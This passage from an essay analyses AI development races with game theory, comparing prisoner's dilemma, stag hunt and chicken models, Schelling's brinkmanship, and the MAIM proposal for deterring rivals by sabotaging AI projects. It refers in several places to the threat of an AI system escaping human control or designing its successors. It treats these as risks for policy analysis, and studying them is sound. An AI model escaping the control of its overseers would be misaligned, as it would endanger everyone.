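| 60 | 27 | 0 | −20 | 3.5 | Both sides prefer a race to joint restraint |

The suicide region is a stag hunt, which is more hopeful than the name suggests. As in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, the game is never chicken. In chicken, the worst outcome is for both sides to race, but in this model the payoff for that (P) is always halfway between the payoffs for racing alone (T) and yielding alone (S), so it can't be the worst.

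The cancellation also depends on the disaster hurting both sides equally. If a regulator made the leader alone forfeit money for deploying an unsafe system, the penalty would lower only the leader's payoff and so would deter it. Tan calculates that a penalty of 2D, twice the damage from global ruin, would raise the deployment threshold to the point where the two states together expect to gain, which is 51.25 here. He admits that nobody could post that much collateral, but smaller sums would still raise the threshold. Guaranteeing the follower about 49% of the prize would have the same effect as the full penalty.

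### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, use a simpler model. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them will get AGI first and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, each loses c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

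A country that accelerates alone gains (½ − x)(A − B) from the better chance of coming first, but loses c. The main result is that the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game if c is larger. With these payoffs, that coordination game is a stag hunt. But once its rival has accelerated, a country loses c whether or not it joins in. So it always wants to accelerate if its rival does, however large c is, which is another form of Tan's cancellation.

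For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 25%. Accelerating alone then gains a country 20, before subtracting c for the risk. If c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, each would rather stay at the baseline pace if the other did.

In a second version of the model, the race runs over many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries earn interim returns on the AI they already have. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, mutual restraint can be stable even when the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma, as long as countries earn enough more per round from restraint than from accelerating alone. With c at 10, the extra return needed per round is 1.1 if p is 90% and 10 if p is 50%. Countries that expect AGI soon therefore have much less reason to be patient.

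The countries can also threaten to accelerate for good if either breaks an agreement. Suppose the interim returns are the same at either pace. Cheating then pays only if

(1 − p)(½ − x)(A − B) > c.

A country that cheats improves its chance of coming first only if AGI arrives before the other country reacts, but it adds to the risk either way. With p at 90%, the left side is only 2, so a c of 10 deters cheating, although it did not in a single round. Deterrence requires each country to see what the other is doing, which is why the report puts so much weight on verification. The threat to race in response would also be much less believable in chicken, where a cheated country would do better to yield than to join a ruinous race.

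In the appendix to the RAND report, Abraham and colleagues dismiss chicken because it would require implausible conditions, such as a negative c, which would mean that hurried development benefited both countries. But that conclusion assumes that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. They list this assumption as a limitation and say that the game would change if a second accelerating country made catastrophe more likely.

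### When a second racer adds risk

It is easy to see how the RAND game would change. Let a second accelerating country add a further cost d, which both pay. The game is then chicken if

c < (½ − x)(A − B) < d.

For the game to be Chicken, the gain from accelerating must outweigh the risk that the first country to accelerate creates, but not the risk that the second one adds. If the gain is 20, as in the example, the first risk (c) is 10 and the second (d) is 25, then T is 70, R is 60, S is 30 and P is 25, so a country facing a determined rival should yield. This calculation, like the others in this part of the section, extends the published model.

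Tan's model responds in the same way. He assumes that waiting has no effect on the odds of catastrophe, but also that safety improves with research time, and a state with no rival close behind could take more time. Under his learning curve, doubling the time squares the chance of failure. Suppose a race forces deployment when the chance of failure is 20%, while a state left alone would take twice as long and reduce it to 4%. With a prize of 10 and a disaster of 100, T becomes 4.6, S becomes −4 and P stays at −16.5. R is still 0, so the game is chicken.

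The size of the disaster now matters again. A state does better by yielding if

0.16D > (0.8V − 1)/2,

where 0.16 is the risk that its presence in the race adds, and the right side is what it gains from an even chance of leading. With a prize of 10, yielding is better for any disaster worse than about 22. If the disaster is as bad as 1,000, even a lone racer with a 4% chance of failure expects to lose, and restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does.

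Tan comes close to this conclusion himself. In discussing inspections, he says a leader that knows its rival can't deploy for a long time can ignore the competition and put safety first. That knowledge would make yielding worthwhile. He also warns that a state that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system, so inspections could be dangerous late in the race.

It is harder to say whether a second racer adds much risk. The game theorist Conitzer (2026) took up the problem in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* after an October 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then does the same. Some people at the workshop had called the race a prisoner's dilemma, and others had objected. In Conitzer's game, starting recursive self-improvement is worth 1 to the side that does it and 0 to the other, and it causes each side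 expected damage r.

If the risks from two projects add up, the result depends only on r. When r is ¼, both sides start and are glad to. When it is ¾, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is 1½, neither should start, whatever the other does. Conitzer then supposes that the risks don't add up, because such projects either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which. With r at 1½, each side now prefers to do whatever the other does. He compares this to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If one neighbour lights candles and the house is flammable, it will burn down anyway, so the other may as well enjoy candles too.

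Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in that situation, since both neighbours could leave their candles unlit. His best explanation is that they used to light tiny, harmless candles and kept up the habit when only large ones were available. AI developers may likewise be continuing a competition that was fairly safe when the systems were weaker.

He thinks the truth lies somewhere between risks that add up and risks that don't, but no case in that range produces chicken in his game. Racing alone is worthwhile only if r is below 1, and yielding to a racer is worthwhile only if the second project adds more than 1 in damage. For both to hold, as chicken requires, the second project would have to be more dangerous than the first.

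That condition is demanding partly because his payoffs give each side the full benefit of its project even when both go ahead. In a contest with one winner, a second racer gets only a chance at the prize, so a smaller added risk is enough to deter it. With the payoffs from the earlier worked example (10 for winning, −2 for losing and −100 for catastrophe), suppose that each developer has its own independent chance of causing a disaster, and that haste doesn't change that chance. The game is chicken if the chance is between about 5.8% and 9.1%. Below that range the second racer adds too little risk to make yielding worthwhile, and above it neither developer wants to race alone.

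The assumption that the developers' risks are independent matters a great deal. Suppose instead that there is a 6% chance that nobody can control such a system, however careful they are, and a 2% chance that any given developer blunders. The solo risk is about 7.9%, well inside the range, but a second racer raises it only to 9.7%. The combined risk would have to reach about 13.2% for yielding to be better, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. People who worry that alignment may be impossible in principle, or beyond anyone's present understanding, should therefore doubt that yielding adds much safety, while those who worry mainly about rushed testing and ordinary mistakes have more reason to think it does.

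Yielding can also help in another way, even if the second racer adds no danger of its own. In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only the leader's capability creates risk, but a disaster ends both firms' profits. If the firms are level and one pauses, its rival can wait for safety to catch up. The rival has a reason to wait because it wants to avoid disaster too, and its waiting also protects the firm that paused.

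In this model, high risk does stop a race. In one version, safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or a safe pace is possible. Above 1, constant racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Tan's result differs because his states make a single decision about a system whose risk is fixed at that moment, while these firms can change the risk by changing their speed.

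### If racing alone is dangerous enough, nobody wants to win

In chicken, each side hopes to race while the other yields. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state should dread racing alone. They adopt, without defending, two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions has reason to avoid the race.

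A weapon that could overcome a nuclear deterrent would threaten the survival of every other nuclear power, and they might attack the data centres and chip factories before it was ready. The state building it could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand what it was doing, couldn't find out, or expected to win themselves. If they didn't understand, there would be no race. Hiding such a large project would be very hard. Rivals that expected to win would have to be so close behind that there was no time for safety.

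A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it built. A decisive lead implies a very sudden jump in capability, since rivals could match or disrupt slow progress, and a sudden jump gives researchers the least time to develop methods of control. An uncontrolled system would by assumption be stronger than any army. If researchers did manage to control it, the few people in charge would have as great an advantage over their own country as over its enemies, and Katzke and Futerman think this could end liberal democracy.

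Competition makes most of these dangers worse, but a state racing alone would face them too. A rival that has stopped building its own superintelligence may have even more reason to bomb someone else's. These dangers lower T below R.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for each side if both cooperate, 2 for racing alone, 1 for each if both race and 0 for cooperating alone. (Their printed matrix lists the column player first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will hold back too. They argue that verification therefore need not be close to perfect.

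The same paper shows how a state could still decide to race. Suppose the United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 90% chance of controlling it and a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as extinction whether or not China keeps control. It therefore builds, because a 10% risk is smaller than a 20% one. If it thought China less than 10% likely to go ahead, it would hold back. But it would never yield to a China that was racing, because it considers defeat as bad as extinction. The paper's assumptions make racing alone unattractive and yielding pointless, and either is enough to rule out chicken.

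The argument that racing alone doesn't pay is strongest for a state that cares only about survival. Supremacy gives such a state nothing it wouldn't have if both sides held back, so even a small risk of ruin is too much. But some advocates of racing want more than survival. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A government that valued such superiority would weigh it against the risk of losing control, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how large that risk is.

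Katja Grace makes a similar argument without assumptions about what states want. In a classic arms race, she wrote in Time in 2023, one side can at least possibly get ahead and win, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". Rushing could then be the losing move even for someone entirely selfish. She says this depends on, among other things, how much safety a slower pace adds, how bad it is to come second, and how much the danger rises if others speed up. In her 2022 survey of AI researchers, nearly half of more than 550 respondents put at least a 10% chance on high-level machine intelligence having extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. In the worked example, racing alone is not worthwhile if the risk is above 9.1%, so it would not be worthwhile for a racer who faced the level of risk those researchers gave.

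Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. The fact that companies are rushing to build AI doesn't show that the incentives favour rushing. Chess champions might likewise play chess as hard as they can when all the prizes are for checkers. Grace compares the race to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

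The Trojan horse picture helps explain why T might be low, but it is misleading about S. The soldiers in a Trojan horse sack only the city that let them in, so a city that holds back is safe from its rival's mistake. The catastrophe in an AI race would reach everyone. A more accurate picture would put both sides inside the same walls, where a side might still feel that it had little to lose by pulling in its own horse.

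### Confidence in one's own safety work

Defenders of chicken can reply that a competitor's choice depends on how dangerous it believes racing alone would be. A developer may accept that AI is dangerous and still trust its own engineers. The decision-makers may also gain more from winning than the public would. Grace observes in Time that for most people it may not matter whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it matters a lot to researchers and investors hoping for fame and fortune. Trust in their own engineers and larger private gains both raise T for the people who decide whether to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise find that whether racing alone is worthwhile for a state depends on how bad it thinks a loss of control would be, though they leave differences of belief between the two states to later work.

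This confidence doesn't always support the chicken model, because it often comes with distrust of the rival. Grace imagines a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob, who might go for it anyway. Tan says Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have all reasoned this way in public, each justifying moving fast by the belief that his own side is safer.

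Tan adds this belief to his model by giving the two sides different chances of success. The advantage of leading over following becomes

π(self)V − I + D(π(self) − π(rival)).

He calls the last term the "saviour premium". If a state gives itself an 80% chance of success and its rival 70%, and D is 100, the premium is 10, far more than the cost of deploying. The state would then want to deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing, just to stop its rival from doing so. A worse disaster would strengthen this motive. If the state instead put its rival's chance at 90%, the same term would count against deploying, and the prize would have to be worth more than 13.75 for the state to want to deploy first.

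In the worked example, where both sides have a solo risk of 5%, a developer should yield to a racing rival once the joint-race risk exceeds about 10.5%. But if it rates its own solo risk at 5% and its rival's at 20%, yielding is worth −21.6, and it should stay in the race until the joint risk exceeds about 24.6%. If two developers each believed this of the other, neither would yield for the sake of safety until the joint risk passed that higher threshold. Chicken requires each developer to believe that both it and its rival would be careful enough if racing alone.

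### Added risk and solo risk

Which of these games fits therefore depends mainly on how much a second racer adds to the risk and how risky each side thinks racing alone would be. The game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt if a second racer adds little risk, and chicken if it adds a lot and racing alone still looks worthwhile.

Outsiders might learn something about added risk by checking, for instance, whether developers cut back on testing when a competitor gets close and restore it when the competitor falls behind. They are less likely to determine how a developer rates its solo risk, because the rating is the developer's private judgement of its own competence, and the developer has an interest in the answer.

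The two sides may disagree about either quantity. Suppose one developer thinks the technology itself is the danger and puts the risk at 10% whether one side races or both do. With the payoffs of the worked example, it is in a stag hunt and wants to do whatever its rival does. The other developer thinks haste is the problem and puts the risk at 5% if one side races and 20% if both do. It is in a game of chicken and wants to do the opposite of its rival. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If both race, the second developer wants to stop. Once it stops, the first wants to stop too. The second then wants to race again, and the first wants to follow.

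## Brinkmanship as bargaining through shared risk

In chicken, a threat to race no matter what is hard to believe, because carrying it out against a determined rival would hurt the side that made it. American governments faced the same problem during the Cold War. If Soviet troops had taken West Berlin, an all-out American nuclear attack would have led to the destruction of American cities without getting Berlin back.

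He could, however, have done something that made nuclear war slightly more likely, such as sending an armed convoy up the road to the city. Neither government would have intended a war, but a frightened officer or a misread signal might have started one. A president who would never choose certain nuclear war might accept a 1% chance of it, so his opponent has some reason to believe the threat. Brinkmanship means raising that chance until one side gives way.

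### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling (1980) set out the idea in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He described threats whose outcome the threatener does not fully control. He pictured the brink as a curved slope where a climber risks slipping, and the risk grows the further down he goes. If he is roped to a second climber, he can frighten his partner by edging downwards, though his partner would never believe a threat to jump.

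Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence* (1966) uses a chess example. Both players pay a heavy fine if one has a knight across the centre line while the other has a queen across it. Whoever crosses first is safe, because the other player could follow only by choosing the fine. Schelling then changed the rule so that, while both pieces are across, the referee rolls a die after each move and the players pay only if a one comes up. The second player can now follow, at a one-in-six risk per move, and the outcome depends on who retreats first. Schelling called such contests competitions in risk-taking.

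### How much risk a side should run

Suppose that a side is considering one more step, that the step carries a probability r of disaster, and that the rival will certainly yield if disaster doesn't follow. The step is then worth (1 − r)T + rP on average, while yielding now is worth S. The step is worth taking as long as r is no higher than

(T − S)/(T − P).

This is the side's resolve, the largest risk of shared catastrophe it will run rather than yield. T − S is what it gains by winning instead of losing, and T − P is how much worse disaster is than victory. In the running example, resolve is 2/11, or about 18%, which is just high enough for a player to accept one roll of Schelling's die. If P is −100, resolve falls to 2%.

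In this formula, P has to be the payoff from the disaster itself. If the −10 in the running example stood for a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe worth −100, P would be −100. Resolve depends much more on how much a side dreads losing than on its courage. If yielding were worth −5 instead of −1, the same player would accept a 55% risk.

A rival seldom yields for certain. Let y be the chance that it yields after the step, and suppose that the side will give up itself if the rival doesn't. The largest acceptable risk becomes

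y(T − S)/(y(T − S) + S − P).

| Chance that the rival yields after the step | Largest acceptable risk if P = −10 | Largest acceptable risk if P = −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| 25% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

The risk a side threatens to create has to be large enough to move the rival but small enough for that side to accept. If two sides have identical payoffs and each is sure that the other is about to give in, no level of risk meets both conditions. A risk above 18% would make the rival back down, but it would also be too much for the side creating it. Brinkmanship therefore exploits differences in what the two sides stand to lose or in what each believes about the other.

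Those beliefs can take both sides well past their limits. Suppose that they take turns, that each step carries a 5% risk of disaster, and that each side is 80% sure the other is about to yield. At that level of confidence, each side would accept a risk of up to about 15% on its next step, so both keep going. Once a side has survived a step, the risk it ran no longer counts, and the same calculation gives the same answer. The accumulated risk is 18.5% after four steps, which is more than either side would have accepted at the outset for certain victory, and 40% after ten.

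A sensible side would lower its estimate of the chance that the rival will yield each time the rival failed to do so. With these payoffs, it should stop once it thinks that chance is below about 24%. The number of steps this takes depends on how wrong its first estimate was.

### Powell's models of nuclear crises

The political scientist Robert Powell built this kind of learning into formal models in a 1988 article on nuclear brinkmanship and in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan cites both works on the nuclear standoff, which he contrasts with the AI race.

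In Powell's model, a challenger moves first and can accept things as they are, launch an all-out attack, or start a crisis by doing something that might get out of hand. If it starts a crisis, the defender can submit, attack, or raise the risk further, and then the challenger faces the same choice. This continues until one side submits or attacks, or until disaster happens by chance. Because each side could retaliate after an attack, neither gains by launching one, so the outcome depends on how much risk each side will tolerate. Each side knows its own resolve but has only a rough idea of the other's.

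The risk in brinkmanship comes entirely from what the two sides don't know about each other. If each knew exactly how much risk the other would accept, there would be no crisis, because the less resolute side would see that it would eventually have to submit and would do so at once to avoid the danger.

For the same reason, the more resolute side doesn't always win. Suppose one side has the payoffs from the running example, which give it a resolve of 18%, while the other values disaster at −19, which gives it a resolve of 10%. Each step carries a 5% risk. If the first side thinks its opponent has only a 10% chance of yielding, it won't accept a risk above 2.2%, so it gives up. If the second side is 80% sure of winning, it will accept a risk of about 8%, so it presses on and wins. Both sides therefore have a reason to seem tougher, or less rational, than they are.

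Brinkmanship assumes that a war can start without anyone choosing it. According to a policy roundtable from RJISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Schelling's strategy rests on a strong possibility of inadvertent war. Some scholars doubt that possibility. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, writes in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that there is strong historical evidence against wars starting by accident. If leaders were confident that wars don't start by accident, they would have little reason to fear a threat that leaves something to chance. But brinkmanship needs only a small risk, and a small risk is hard to see in the historical record. If twenty nuclear crises each carried a 2% chance of disaster, there would still be about a two-in-three chance that all of them passed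 safely.

### What decided real crises

In Powell's early models, the outcome of a nuclear crisis depends on resolve and information. A natural alternative is that the side with the stronger arsenal wins. Matthew Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, tested this alternative on twenty crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. He divided them into 52 observations, each recording how one state fared against one opponent, and counted a win if the state achieved its basic goals. States with the larger arsenal won 54% of the time, compared with 15% for states with the smaller one.

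Kroenig argues that strength is a source of resolve, because a state with more warheads expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and so will run a higher risk of one. In the running example, if disaster were worth −8 instead of −10 to one side, its resolve under the formula would rise from 18% to 22%.

In the same year Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*. They studied more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour. Threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20% of the time, and threats by other states about 32%. Nuclear states may make harder demands, but Sechser and Fuhrmann still found no nuclear advantage after allowing for this. They reason that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing what is in dispute, and that using them would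 do too much harm to the state making the threat.

The two studies measure different things. Kroenig compared larger with smaller arsenals in crises where both sides had nuclear weapons, and he included states that were only trying to keep what they had. Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having nuclear weapons helps a state extract a concession. Both could be right if an advantage in warheads helps in a standoff but rarely wins a concession. Kroenig's sample also has fewer independent cases than its size suggests. Each pair of opponents appears twice, once from each side, so one state's win is usually the other's loss. Several pairs also come from the same crisis.

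Neither study measures resolve directly, which would require knowing how much risk leaders were privately willing to take. Dan Reiter, another political scientist, finds that leaders seldom try brinkmanship, because they prefer to keep a way out, and that it has a poor record when they do.

Kroenig's result doesn't apply to a race whose danger is a loss of control over AI. A larger arsenal might reduce the damage its owner suffers in a nuclear war, but a lead in AI would give a developer no protection from an uncontrolled system that ruins everyone. The lead might still raise the developer's resolve by making victory more likely or more valuable. Kroenig's mechanism is more relevant where the shared danger is a war over AI.

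### When the danger comes from AI itself

An AI race resembles brinkmanship if each more capable system is a step down Schelling's slope. One developer builds a system that might escape control, and its rival must either match it, adding more risk, or drop out. With the payoffs used earlier for AI (10 for winning, −2 for losing and −100 for catastrophe), each developer's resolve is 12/110, or 10.9%.

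The danger in a nuclear crisis subsides when one side gives in, but the winner of an AI race gets to continue the dangerous activity. Both sides therefore still face the solo risk, which was 5% in the earlier example.

One might expect this leftover danger to make developers less willing to run risks for victory, but it makes no difference to their resolve. The solo risk, a, affects winning and yielding alike, so it cancels:

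(1 − a)(W − L) / [(1 − a)(W − D)] = (W − L)/(W − D).

Here W, L and D are the payoffs from winning, losing and catastrophe, and the solo risk is the same whichever developer wins. Two developers could therefore run a 10.9% risk to settle who continues, and the winner would then run a further 5% risk alone, for a total of about 15%.

Brinkmanship also needs both sides to see the danger growing. When warships approach a blockade, both governments know where the ships are. In its *Q&A* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, expects a loss of control over AI to come "Gradually, and then suddenly", without clear warning signs. Developers have trouble even predicting what their next model will be able to do. *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of finding software vulnerabilities, and adds that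 a model can gain abilities after its main training is over. A developer may not know how close it is to losing control, and its rival has even less information.

The pace of the steps also matters. Schelling imagined a board game in which players move one piece one square at a time, so they have time to notice mistakes and adapt. He contrasted it with a game in which players can move many pieces any distance at once and a clash is ruinous. Players in the second game seem less likely to reach an understanding before a crisis. Schelling left open whether small steps make cooperation easier or just invite riskier play. AI has mostly advanced in small steps, which suits brinkmanship, but AI systems that design their successors could turn the competition into the second kind of game.

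Schelling's threatener chooses how much risk to create but not whether disaster follows. An AI developer has only limited control even over the amount of risk, because nobody can measure it well. A developer that meant to take a step with a 2% risk of disaster might take one with a 10% risk. Two rivals could then exceed the risk each was willing to accept, even if each judged the other perfectly.

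The analogy is weakest on the purpose of the risk. A government puts its bombers on alert to frighten an opponent, whereas a company trains a stronger model for its capabilities and would do so even if nobody had noticed any danger. The company also has good reason to tell customers, employees and regulators that the model is safe. A rival that believes this has no reason to yield, and one that doesn't believe it may worry more about losing the market. The most risk-tolerant developer can still end up in the lead, but without much bargaining.

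### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States could bargain more deliberately by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that states would do this anyway. They expected that a state would act to stop a rival it saw was about to gain overwhelming power from superintelligence. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction.

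Their proposed escalation ladder starts with covert sabotage and moves up through overt cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities to wider hostilities against targets unconnected with AI. Each step is meant to show that the state taking it is serious and to give its rival a chance to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add talks about what each side would find intolerable, inspections, and restraint in protecting AI projects, since very heavy protection can itself look threatening.

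The ladder is brinkmanship because its upper steps could lead to a war that neither side wants. Its lower steps work differently. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that sabotage is meant to stop a project, whereas nuclear retaliation would punish an attack after it happened. They therefore dismiss complaints that MAIM lacks the assured retaliation that nuclear deterrence depends on.

That answer is open to an objection from RAND. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a state that halts its project loses the project, which is about all it would lose if a rival sabotaged it. In the terms of chicken, sabotage alone doesn't push P below S, so a state might as well race and hope the sabotage fails. To deter it, the rival has to add something worse, most obviously the risk of war.

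Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money and time on protection, it might choose slower and less alarming methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable case that MAIM can slow development, but a weaker case that it can create a stable standoff in which nobody builds superintelligence.

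### Who would give way

The formula for resolve gives the best argument that the state threatening sabotage would prevail. Suppose a state that is behind in AI gets 1 if its rival stops, −50 if the rival builds superintelligence alone, and −100 from nuclear war. Its resolve is 51/101, or about 50%. If the leader gets 1 from winning undisturbed, −1 from accepting a joint halt, and −100 from war, its resolve is 2/101, or about 2%. The state that is behind should therefore outlast the leader, because backing down could lead to its subjugation but would only deny the leader supremacy.

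Those payoffs are assumptions, and James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, gives reasons to doubt the −50. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Disarming an opponent would require an enormous number of untested things to go right at once. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city. North Korea has a tiny economy but is fairly safe from invasion. If losing the AI race is worth −5 to a nuclear power, its resolve drops to about 6%, and it has much less reason to threaten war.

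Mueller replies in the same collection that beliefs matter more than the technical facts. A leader who wrongly thought a rival was about to escape retaliation might still attack. He also notes that a state losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy a rival's better one, as a chess player would trade a rook for a queen.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that the leader could deter sabotage. In their example, the United States could promise massive retaliation, harden its data centres and conceal its progress. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than a badly coordinated version of MAIM.

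In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60% likely that China will do enough damage to delay American development by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is then about 25%. These figures are personal judgements, but they show clearly where the disagreement lies. The third estimate is a prediction about who backs down in a game of chicken, and it affects the second, since China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation.

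Delaney expects the United States to back down mainly because its public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about achieving supremacy. A settlement that left both countries powerful would meet most American aims. But politicians might see any concession as weakness. He suggests that a government could avoid looking weak by saying it had slowed down because of its own safety concerns. China would also have to slow its own development, because attacking American projects while racing ahead itself would probably provoke escalation.

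### Red lines and what each side can see

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but it is much harder to tell when an AI project has become intolerable. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without human help. MIRI's essay objects that this is about the latest point at which anyone could react. Each generation of AI speeds up AI research a little more, so a state could creep towards the line without ever clearly crossing it, which strategists call salami slicing.

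The essay also argues that the proposal is circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to win inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be blackmail on a larger scale. The essay instead proposes setting earlier red lines, around the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which states could monitor more easily. This would delay some of AI's benefits.

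Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have suggested that a bad enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how bad, and no rival has brought down the power grid. The example is fair, but the same ambiguity could also protect an AI project. Wildeford and Delaney use much the same American policy to explain why China might not dare to sabotage a data centre.

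The two camps also disagree about how long a recursion would take. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take only days or weeks, too little time for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support drawing lines earlier if it proved faster.

Even with enough time, a state might misread what it saw. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold for the online magazine AI Frontiers, describes two errors. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. They might also focus on chips and miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model built with far less money and hardware than its American counterparts.

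False alarms would be common even with good intelligence, because real bids would be rare. Suppose analysts recognise nine in ten real bids and mistake one in ten ordinary projects for a bid. If one project in twenty is a real bid, about two in three alarms are false.

Arnold fears that this would push both sides to strike early. Each knows that the other might attack if it seemed close to superintelligence, so each has a reason to attack first. More spying would not necessarily help, because a state that can detect a rival's progress through espionage can also copy it. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better surveillance may also make covert sabotage infeasible, leaving a state that wants to uphold deterrence to consider missile strikes, which risk nuclear escalation.

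Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these dangers but blame them on the race. They argue that a state with poor intelligence and a frightening rival might attack whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM, and that talks, inspections and a ladder of smaller responses would at least give it alternatives. This reply is persuasive if states would threaten each other anyway. But Wildeford and Delaney suspect that governments now regard AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unthinkable. If they are right, the reply is weaker, because publicising the logic of sabotage could help create the danger that MAIM is supposed to manage.

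### Whether sabotage could stop a project

A state is more likely to escalate if its first steps fail. According to MIRI's essay, most sabotage would probably delay AI projects without ending them. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay's author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued more slowly. The author admits that this is a limited sample.

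Hendrycks and Khoja think AI is more fragile than that. The most advanced projects rely on huge, conspicuous data centres and on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Delaney adds that a state might not trust its own AI for military purposes if a rival claimed, even falsely, to have tampered with it.

If sabotage only delays a project, the state that carried it out must choose between repeating it, escalating and giving up. MIRI's essay predicts that deterrence will shift from blocking the project to punishing the country, at which point the risk of war becomes serious. Deciding on each further step then resembles the calculation in the running example, except that neither side knows how large the risk is or how close the other is to giving in.

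Some researchers at RAND would rather make AI projects less tempting to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, model their strategy on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry, and want to make the American AI industry better able to survive an attack.

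This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on projects staying vulnerable. Rivals have less reason to sabotage an industry that can absorb the damage, so a false alarm is less likely to start a fight. But the same resilience would protect a state making a real bid for dominance, and a rival convinced it faced such a bid would have only the more severe steps on the escalation ladder left.

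## Whether an AI developer or a state can commit itself to racing

Brinkmanship leaves disaster partly to chance because few rivals would believe a threat of certain disaster. A side can also win at chicken by making itself unable to yield. In the best-known illustration, from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965), one driver pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window once the cars are moving fast. If the other driver sees this, she can only swerve or crash.

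### Why it can help to have fewer options

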